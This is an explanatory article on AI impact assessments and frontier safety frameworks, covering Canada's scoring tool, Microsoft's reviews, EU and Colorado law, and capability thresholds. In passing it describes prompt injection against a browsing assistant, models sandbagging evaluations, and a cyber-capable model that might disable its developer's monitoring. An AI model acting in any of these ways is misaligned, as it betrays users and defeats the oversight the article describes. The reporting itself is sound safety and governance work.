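# Impact assessment and safety review in organisations that build and deploy AI

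## What impact assessment is and how an AI system gets from idea to use

An impact assessment is a structured study, done before a decision, of whom a system will affect, how, how badly, and what the people in charge will do about it. Governments have used impact assessments since 1970, first for projects that could damage the environment and later for databases of personal information. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence now use them to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy, and on what terms.

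The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an organisation that plans to introduce a machine-learning system to help radiologists find breast cancer. Such a system will miss some tumours. Its impact, by IAIA's definition, depends on how many the radiologists would have missed without it and on what else changes once it is in use, such as whether doctors look less carefully at scans it has passed.

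A downstream effect is a consequence of an AI system for people or society that appears once the system is in use. A woman's treatment starting six months late is a downstream effect of the cancer detector, whereas the detector's error rate on a set of test images is a property of the software. Some downstream effects are far from anything the builders had in mind. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, give the example of credit scores, a lending tool that now also helps decide housing applications and insurance premiums. They also distinguish harms from impacts. A harm is something a person experiences, while an impact is the measure an institution records to represent it, and the measure can fail to match the harm. For example, a building project's effect on a city's tax base is easier to quantify than its effect on a neighbourhood's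 sense of community.

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on or for other people. In the example, a software company would be the developer and a hospital the deployer, though one firm can be both, as when it runs its own chatbot for the public. The distinction is not always clear. Under Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions, as the law firm Baker Botts describes it, developers include anyone who sells such a system in the state, builds a component for one, or deliberately modifies another tool until it becomes one. The statute does not define "deploys". The split makes an assessor's work harder because the developer knows the training data and the known faults, while the deployer knows the patients.

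### The stages of a system's life

Everything is still undecided when an organisation chooses the concept. In a company, product managers and executives make the decision. In a public agency, the officials who plan a purchase do. In a few meetings, they can change the purpose, narrow the group of people the system will affect, or drop the idea. This is also the only stage at which people can comfortably ask whether the system should exist. *Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009) quotes a US privacy commission's complaint from 1977 that federal law had no way to ask that question about a record-keeping system. For a deployer that buys its software, the equivalent stage comes before anyone signs the contract. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) adds that deployers get some systems without buying them. Palantir, for example, gave the New Orleans police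 its data-analysis platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

Data and training come next. Engineers and researchers make most of the choices at this stage, such as whose scans go into the training set and what counts as a correct answer, often without thinking of them as choices about people. Changing either takes some effort before training starts. Afterwards, it means training the model again from scratch, which is manageable for a small model but difficult for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. Developers of large models therefore tend to correct a finished model by training it further and adding filters around it.

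Many developers then begin internal deployment, in which their own staff or systems use the model, often before any public release. Research and engineering heads usually make this decision through a less formal process than the one for a launch. Extra monitoring and limits on access are easy to apply at this stage because there are few users and they work for the developer. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is a pilot on one ward.

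At launch, the decision moves up to senior executives. Careful organisations place a release gate here, a point that a system may not pass until a review has approved it. Managers can still easily change who gets access, which uses the terms forbid, how strict the filters are and, in principle, the launch date. The model itself is no longer easy to change, and by now managers also have to consider contracts, announcements and competitors.

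Once the system is in use, the deployer's managers and the developer's product team share control. If the software runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can adjust it overnight or return to an earlier version, but nobody can recall copies of a model that customers have downloaded. Because of updates, the system people are using in March may also differ from the one the reviewers approved in January. Stahl and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of the field, since traditional impact assessment assumes that the subject of the assessment does not change.

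Assessors learn more about a system's effects as time passes, but changing the system also becomes more expensive. Watkins and colleagues point out that before deployment, assessors can reason only from earlier uses, test measurements and design records, while afterwards they can observe and count effects and interview people. Defenders of late assessment argue that the effects nobody could predict are likely to matter most, while defenders of early assessment reply that a finding is more useful when the design can still change. Both are right, so most guidance asks for repeated assessment.

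### The steps of an assessment

Stahl and colleagues searched for published methods of assessing AI's impact, found 181 candidate documents, and kept the 38 that told a reader how to carry out an assessment. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies and five from companies or industry groups. The methods differ a good deal in length and ambition but agree roughly on the sequence. So does the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), whose headings run from timing and responsibilities through to approval and monitoring. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that ISO/IEC expects to develop, provide or use AI. In outline:

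1. Decide whether the system needs an assessment. A tool that merely speeds up an existing process may not, and the work can stop there.
2. Describe the system: its purpose, its data, the setting in which it will run, and the uses its makers do not intend but can reasonably expect.
3. Identify the people it will affect, including those who never touch it, and find representatives who can legitimately speak for them.
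4. Rate each possible harm by likelihood and severity. Many methods turn the answers into a score, as Canada's government does for its own agencies, though Stahl and colleagues warn that such grading can be highly subjective.
5. Choose safeguards, meaning measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as a filter, an access limit or a human who can overrule the machine. Whatever danger is left over is the residual risk.
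6. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk, sends the system back for changes, or abandons it.
7. Monitor the system in use, and begin again if the technology, the law or the evidence changes. The duty ends only when the organisation switches the system off.

Here is an example of the fourth step done well. Suppose the cancer detector screens 200,000 women a year, and the assessor expects a particular fault to delay treatment for one in 10,000, or 20 women a year. If the hospital thinks 20 is too many, it can pay for a second human reading of doubtful scans, estimate the new figure, and compare that estimate with the records a year later.

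Assessments most often prove ineffective at the sixth step. Watkins and colleagues observe that an assessment supplies information that somebody else may or may not act on, and does not itself reduce harm. Few of the 38 methods include a penalty for skipping the assessment. Most appeal to its benefits, but in 2023 Stahl and colleagues still considered it unclear whether those benefits occur.

### Where the method came from

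The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969. It was the first federal statute to rely on an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). Before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official had to describe its effects, any unavoidable damage, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would permanently commit. Other agencies commented, and the public could read the result.

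The statute governs procedure only. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that it does not oblige an agency to favour the environment, so an agency may find that a project will do harm, document this properly, and go ahead. But opponents sue over missing or inadequate statements, agencies frequently lose, and the courts then halt the project until the agency has done the required work. Much of the statute's effect comes from these lawsuits, which matters to anyone who hopes to apply the model to AI.

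Environmental assessment spread to most countries in the following decades. According to Clarke, its application to privacy grew out of environmental impact statements and "technology assessment", the studies that an office of the US Congress produced between 1972 and 1995. The term goes back at least to an ordinance in Berkeley, California, from the early 1970s, but the practice became common only from the mid-1990s. By then people living near big projects had grown cynical about statements that glossed over problems, and the word "assessment" was meant to shift attention from the document to the process behind it. Clarke reserves the name "privacy impact assessment" for a process that, unlike an audit, looks ahead. It must also go beyond legal compliance and consider the interests of the people affected as well as the sponsor's, and senior managers must engage with it themselves instead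 of leaving junior staff to fill in a checklist.

Legislators made impact assessment compulsory in stages. Section 208 of the US *E-Government Act of 2002*, as summarised by the Department of Justice, requires federal agencies to assess new information technology that handles identifiable personal data and, in general, to publish the result. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) extended a similar duty to private companies wherever data processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them.

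In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, and in April 2018 Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, proposed a general scheme for public agencies. An agency would assess its own systems, let outside researchers examine them, tell the public before acquiring one, invite comments, and give people a way to challenge a bad assessment or an unfair use. Publicity and outside research were new, since European data protection assessments need not be published. Selbst later wrote that all such schemes aim to make builders think about consequences before these become too hard to correct, and to leave a record that regulators and the public can learn from.

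Lawmakers have not moved steadily in that direction. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required annual impact assessments for "high-risk" systems, but on 14 May 2026, before it could take effect, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes it as centred on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

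### Ordinary harms and severe risks

All of this history concerns ordinary harms, such as an unfair refusal of a loan, a leak of medical records, or a chatbot that makes a lonely user lonelier. They are ordinary because they happen to particular people during normal use, though they can still ruin a life. The older assessment methods are of little use for severe or catastrophic risks, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that disables essential services, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Human rights were the most frequent concern in the 38 methods that Stahl and colleagues studied, followed by concerns such as bias and privacy. Fewer had a dedicated discussion of safety, and only one distinguished short-term from long-term risks. The sample closed in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots reached the public.

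Companies usually review ordinary harms and severe risks through separate teams and documents, for decent reasons. The hospital can check its estimate of 20 delayed treatments against next year's records. Nobody has such records for an AI-assisted pandemic, so if one reviewer puts the chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, their estimates of expected deaths differ a thousandfold and no data can show which is closer. Reviewers of severe risks therefore mostly test what a model can do and whether the safeguards would hold, which requires biologists and security specialists. Privacy lawyers and product-policy staff handle ordinary harms. They study a particular product in a particular setting, because a model that is harmless in a spelling checker may be unfair in a hiring tool. They typically write an internal assessment, which the law often requires. The severe-risk team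 follows a frontier safety framework, the company's published rules for testing frontier models for severe risks and acting on the results. It reports its findings in a system card, a document published with a model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards, and often some ordinary harms too.

The split makes it unclear who should assess some harms. For example, a slight worsening of mood in each of a hundred million users is an ordinary kind of harm, but the total is enormous.

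### Five views and what divides them

Specialists disagree about which part of the review process deserves the most trust. Advocates of structured assessment want an organisation to study whom a system will affect before building it, while plans are still easy to change. Advocates of capability tests want developers to measure what a finished model can do and to block its release if it crosses a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability set in advance) without the stronger safeguards required at that level. Supporters of staged release would widen access in steps, with monitoring and the option to withdraw the system, because they expect real use to reveal things that laboratory tests cannot. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to present a written, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and an independent judge to try to refute it.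 Sceptics think none of these reviews will change much unless someone outside the commercial chain of command can stop a release.

The camps disagree partly about facts. Early assessment is well worth the effort if people can foresee most harmful effects before release. If they can't, staged release looks better, at least for harms that someone can still undo. The camps also disagree about when review has to happen, and in particular whether launch is already too late for a model that has been in use inside the company for months. They weigh benefits against harms differently, and some doubt that the two can be measured on one scale. They also disagree about whether companies follow a safety finding when doing so hurts the business, and about which changes to the process, if any, alter what gets released.

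## The case for a structured assessment before building

Advocates of early assessment argue mainly that problems cost less to fix before a system is built. Suppose a government department wants software to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. At a planning meeting, someone mentions that applicants with severe depression often miss deadlines, so the old case files record many of them as having dropped their claims. The department can then correct the files before anyone trains a model on them, and the correction might take a few weeks. If the problem is found after training, the department must also retrain the model and test it again. After launch, it must also find the people it wrongly refused, reopen their claims and pay what it owes them, and some of them will have died or stopped answering letters.

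A meeting of engineers and programme managers may well not mention the depressed applicants, though. A form helps because someone has to fill in each box. Canada's federal form, for example, has questions on whether a project serves disadvantaged groups, how it affects people with disabilities, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. Answering them takes some time and a few phone calls to people who know the applicants, but no unusual moral imagination.

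The completed form is also useful to people outside the project. Private firms build most AI systems, including those that governments use, and the public rarely learns what choices went into them. If the department wrote before launch that it expected no particular effect on people with mental illness, an applicant's lawyer, an auditor or a journalist can hold it to that statement a year later.

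Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* attributes two aims to such assessments, which are to make builders think ahead and to create a record for everyone else. The second is easier to achieve, since the record has some value even when the team that wrote it changed nothing. Reisman and colleagues also hoped that public agencies would become better at judging fairness and due process by assessing their own systems.

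Selbst also identifies the main weakness, which is that the scheme depends on the willing cooperation of the people creating a system. Only they have the information and expertise to assess it, so they will inevitably have some discretion over the result.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's government has tried to limit that discretion with a points system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The version dated 28 May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department is mitigating it.

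The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment twice. A department first completes it at the beginning of the design phase, so that the result can determine which safeguards the project needs. Just before the system goes into production, the department completes the assessment again to check that the answers describe the system the engineers built, and publishes this second version in English and French. The department's lawyers are involved from the concept stage, before anyone develops or buys anything. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for all these steps.

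The risk questions fall into six areas:

- **Project:** why the department wants to automate, whom the programme serves, and whether it needs new legal authority.
- **System:** what the software can do and who developed it.
- **Algorithm:** whether it can explain its outputs, whether it goes on learning in use, and how it uses protected characteristics such as race or sex.
- **Decision:** a single question about the kind of administrative decision involved.
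- **Impact:** possible effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, with their duration and reversibility.
- **Data:** whether the system uses personal information, how sensitive it is, and what the department has done about bias and accuracy.

The points for each answer add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The 41 mitigation questions produce a separate score of at most 77. Ten of those points are for consultation, and the other 67 cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way for people to contest a decision. The department deducts 15% from the raw impact score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, and deducts nothing otherwise. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

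| Level | Score | Impact | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Not required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Required |
| III | 51–75% | High | Required |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Required |

The peer review rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Higher levels require more demanding peer review and more human involvement in each decision. At every level, the department must also take legal advice, test the system, monitor its outcomes and let people challenge decisions.

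A Level I rating carries few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage a benefits workload gives a raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the form, which put the tool at Level I. The department therefore did not have to arrange a peer review, publish a notice, or analyse how the tool would affect people differently according to sex and other characteristics.

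A department cannot lower its level by carrying out the safeguards that the level requires. To do that, it has to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, and for those that affect many people. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes repeated revisions to the form's questions and scoring, and the officials in charge call the form a work in progress, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

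### A worked score

For the disability benefit tool, the department's answers might add up as follows. The maximums are official, but the scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Benefit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **98** |

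The raw score is 98 out of 169, or 58%, which is Level III. The department earns 61 of 77 mitigation points, or 79%, for consulting disability groups, keeping an audit trail and setting up an appeal route. That is just short of the threshold for a deduction, so the project stays at Level III. One more point would bring the mitigation score to 81%, and the department would then deduct 15% from the raw score. That would leave 83.3, or 49% of the maximum, which is Level II.

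A single point can therefore decide how much review the project gets. Managers who notice this will look for the extra point. They may find it by adding a real safeguard, as the designers of the deduction presumably intended, or by rereading a question and changing their answer to yes. But the deduction moves a project from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between about 51% and 59%, and a project with the maximum raw score would still be at Level IV.

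The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A team that does not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department should get no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, it means an unknown danger counts the same as no danger. Suppose the department buys its tool from a vendor that will not say how it collected the training data, and 14 of the 30 points for data depend on those answers. The raw score drops to 84, just under 50%, and the project is rated Level II without any deduction for safeguards. A cautious scheme would give unknown risks the highest score, which would also give departments a reason to press the vendor for answers.

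Another drawback of adding up the areas is that careful data handling can offset severe effects on people in the total. The impact questions account for 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 31% and reach only Level II. This case is extreme, because real systems that can ruin people's lives usually collect points in other areas as well.

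### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft sorts systems by what people will use them for. It describes three categories in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, an account of its practices published by the OECD. Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, which Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI sets and updates. Sensitive uses could significantly affect individuals or society, for example people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Unsupported uses are reasonably foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or ones it advises customers to avoid.

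The product team completes a Responsible AI Impact Assessment, and the accompanying guidance helps the team think through unsupported uses. If the team finds a sensitive use, it must notify the central office and go through additional governance steps. The disability benefit tool would clearly qualify as a sensitive use, since it decides whether someone has an income. Good data handling could not exempt it, because the category depends on the use and not on a total score. In this respect Microsoft's trigger is better than Canada's score. However, the trigger still depends on the product team to recognise and report a sensitive use, and the office that receives the report belongs to the same company.

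According to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), in 2024 the company reviewed every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of its own Phi models. A team for sensitive uses and emerging technologies also advised on higher-risk cases, with notable growth in healthcare and the sciences. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026, the company has re-engineered its internal Responsible AI Standard and trained nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers. These figures are good evidence that review is routine at Microsoft, but an outsider would learn more from the number of products that reviewers sent back or stopped.

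Microsoft also publishes selected cases, including one on Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets the company's assistant carry out tasks on websites. The team first listed the risks to privacy and the risk of prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page tricks the assistant into following a stranger's instructions. Testers used this early assessment to decide what to attack, then tried realistic attacks. The team added several layers of safeguards, and Microsoft launched the feature as a preview, with user controls and a way to send feedback. Because Microsoft chooses which cases to publish, they are unlikely to include one in which the review failed.

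An organisation with fewer staff than Microsoft can base its process on the international standard ISO/IEC 42005. ISO (2025) recommends assessments from design through to monitoring after launch. These should consider foreseeable uses as well as planned ones, and effects on groups and society as well as on individual users. The standard is a companion to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI across a whole organisation. ISO/IEC 42005 is only guidance, so a company can adopt as much of it as it likes. It costs 181 Swiss francs, which is little for a company but may deter a benefit claimant who wants to know what a proper assessment looks like.

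### What more than sixty companies reported

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how companies assess AI. It reports research that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works closely with corporate privacy officers, carried out over much of 2024. The Forum's staff read companies' public documents, held a workshop in July with more than 20 member companies, and then held dozens of individual meetings. They consulted over 60 companies, both developers and deployers, and promised them anonymity, which probably made people franker about their difficulties. But companies that join a privacy organisation, or agree to talk to one, are likely to be better organised than most, so the average company may well be doing less.

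Most of the companies take the same four steps, though not always in the same order. They decide that a system needs an assessment, gather information about the model and the system around it, weigh risks against benefits for a particular use, and choose ways to manage the risks and test whether these work. Many repeat the process. For example, a company may first assess whether to let a product team develop an application, then carry out another assessment around launch and more after significant changes. So at least some companies assess applications before building them, as advocates of early assessment recommend.

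They first struggle to gather information. Many companies build products on another developer's model and need to know how the developer trained it, on what data, and what faults the developer already knows about, but often they cannot find out. Some suppliers treat the answers as commercial secrets. Others do not have them, because the training data are too vast to inspect or because nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its outputs. Sometimes the contact at the supplier is a salesperson or lawyer who has never worked on the subject. If the company gets the model through a vendor, the developer may not have told the vendor either.

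Several companies said that suppliers had become more forthcoming in recent years, and some developers publish system cards. A bank said that its regulators expect it to question third parties, and another company found that citing legal obligations and the risk to the supplier's reputation helped. This works for a bank, but a small charity that buys a chatbot has no regulator to back its questions and too little business to withhold. Berrick advises asking fewer questions, finding someone at the supplier who can answer them, and considering another product where appropriate.

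Companies also take shortcuts. Some save time by scrutinising well-known or existing suppliers less closely, but a famous developer's model can be just as unsuitable for judging disability claims as an obscure one's. Others use one assessment for several similar applications because they cannot keep up with their own product teams, although there is little guidance on how similar the applications have to be.

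The other persistent difficulty is judging whether a mitigation works. A company worried that a chatbot invents facts can adjust the system and monitor its outputs, but it then has to decide whether the remaining errors are few enough. According to Berrick, such judgements are hard because some risks are a matter of subjective judgement, many have no standard measure, and some systems operate in settings that nobody can fully predict. Suppose the benefits department has an officer check every refusal. To tell whether this helps, the department has to measure how many wrong refusals the officer catches, which requires a sample of claims for which someone has independently established the right answer. Few forms require anything so laborious. Canada's mitigation score, for instance, gives points for having measures in place, so a department could earn points for an appeal route that hardly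 anyone manages to use.

### What the law requires of deployers

Canada's directive binds only federal departments. For other deployers, lawmakers postponed or removed duties to assess AI in 2026. As of early December, neither the European Union's new assessment nor Colorado's replacement law applies yet. In Europe, the GDPR still requires a data protection assessment for high-risk uses of personal data.

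Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for running critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, or ordinary private employers that screen job applicants with AI.

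RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in 2026. The deployer must describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the categories of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
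6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends a completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises products on sale. In similar cases the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, or one by the provider, and it must update the information when something changes. None of the six items is a decision about whether to go ahead, so under Article 27 a deployer could describe a serious risk accurately, send in the template and start using the system the same day, though other parts of the act may prevent this.

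The high-risk rules, including Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. The regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems lawfully on the market before the relevant date also get a grace period until their design changes significantly.

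The amendments also make the assessment easier to complete. A deployer that has already done a data protection assessment may refer to it or copy in the relevant parts, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template, possibly with an automated tool. This saves duplicated work, but it may also encourage deployers to treat the assessment as an appendix to a privacy document, even though a bank can handle someone's personal data properly and still harm them by wrongly refusing a loan.

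Article 25 addresses the problem that Berrick's companies described. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Deployers should benefit indirectly, because they rely on what the provider can tell them.

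Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI act rather than just postponing it. From 30 June 2026, the act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, as well as the annual assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to mounting concern about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the replacement covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

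The new law mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a consumer who receives an adverse decision is entitled to disclosures about it and can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. Consumers can also request the personal data the system used and have factual errors corrected. The attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before enforcing the law.

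These rights are worth having, and they probably help a person with a mistaken entry in their file more than an unread assessment would. But they are a poor way to find a design fault. If a model wrongly refuses people with depression because of how someone labelled old case files, each of them has to notice the error, request a review and persist with it, and people with severe depression are among the least likely to do so. An assessment before building would at least have given one official the job of looking for the problem.

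### Self-scored forms and low scores

A department that scores its own project has a reason to score it low, since a higher level brings more work and delay. The score can be too low even if everyone is honest, because people who have spent a year planning a system tend to believe in it and to see almost any effect on others as "moderate". In the Canadian tool's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation method and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

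Defenders can reply that many of the questions are factual. Optimism does not change whether a system uses personal information or who developed it, and the secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide documentary evidence. But the 20 impact questions, whose answers matter most to the people affected, require much more judgement.

Publication is the broadest safeguard because it applies at every level. Advocacy groups, journalists and opposition politicians can read the answers and dispute them, and officials who expect this have some reason to be careful. Publication works only if departments file the forms and someone outside government knows enough to spot a doubtful answer. But early on, Research Money cited a newspaper's finding that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself.

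Peer review brings in people with the necessary knowledge. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows a range of reviewers, including government experts, university staff, researchers from unions and advocacy groups, and outside vendors. It also recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible. Some critics want affected communities to lead the assessment. The department picks the reviewers itself, which is a weakness, though reviewers with reputations of their own may still be blunt.

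Sign-off makes a named senior person answerable for the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve an assessment before it is published, and the 2026 instructions now list approval among a department's duties. An official whose name is on the form will probably read it more carefully. But that official usually also wants the programme to launch on time, so approval is better at preventing careless answers than overly optimistic ones.

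The more serious gap is that a department's own answers determine its project's impact level, and peer review starts only at Level II. A department that scores its project at Level I therefore avoids the reviewers who might have questioned the score. Level I also requires no public notice, so the people affected may not know that there is a form to look up. Having the secretariat re-score a random sample of Level I projects would address this more directly than stricter review of projects that departments have already rated as high impact.

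## The case for capability tests that can block a release

An impact assessment starts from a system's intended use, which is not much help with a frontier model because the same model may draft letters for one customer and help another grow a pathogen. Supporters of capability tests start from what the model can do. They argue that the worst harms require abilities few people have, and that a model without those abilities cannot give them to a terrorist or a thief. The developer can test for them before release, while it can still withhold the model.

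Supporters also want companies to decide early what happens after a bad result, because commercial pressure on launch day can make almost any result look acceptable. If the company published a rule a year earlier, an executive who wants to launch without the required safeguards has to break or rewrite it, and other people may notice.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

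### From threat model to decision

A framework begins with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI system to cause a particular catastrophe and what currently prevents it. One threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns a would-be terrorist who has basic technical training but lacks the expertise to make a biological weapon. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The path from the model to the harm must be plausible, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI finds that three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds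 up AI research.

The developer uses the threat model to decide where to put the capability threshold. For the would-be terrorist, the threshold is the point at which a model gives meaningful help beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of 2021's tools. The fixed date matters because if developers compared each new model with the chatbots already available, every model might seem to add only a little, however much help the latest one gave.

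Developers can't give a model to a thousand amateurs and see how many build weapons, so they rely on evaluations that stand in for that experiment. OpenAI runs automated tests before each release that the framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Its biological tests cover the process from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, check whether the automated scores reflect the model's real capabilities. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and give it the best tools available, because the ordinary version would decline the questions and its refusals would reveal little about what a determined attacker could extract.

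These substitutes can overstate or understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from 2026, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish it. A model may do well in a virology exam and still be unable to talk an amateur through a failed experiment. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy is then to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

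Developers add a safety margin because models improve between tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company if a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Suppose experts associate a score of 80% with danger, scores have been rising by four points a month, and the company tests every three months. A model that scores 68% today could reach 80% by the next test, so the alert threshold should be 68% or lower. Few real tests have scores that rise this steadily or correspond this clearly to danger. Anthropic used to require a fixed sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

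If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards and show that they work. OpenAI lists the plausible routes to harm and matches each with a defence. It can argue that the model will not help malicious users, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Evidence might include how much effort expert attackers need to get past the model's refusals, and how quickly staff fix a weakness after learning of it. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but now calls that approach flawed. It reports separately on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate.

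The final step is a decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger.

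| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a single broad instruction |
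| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI may finish training a model at the High level, but may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. But for High capability in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only the security controls. For High capability in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model itself before using it internally on a large scale, because a model that can break into other people's systems might also disable OpenAI's monitoring.

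A test at launch comes too late for a model at the Critical level, because a spy could steal the model or it could cause harm itself during development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

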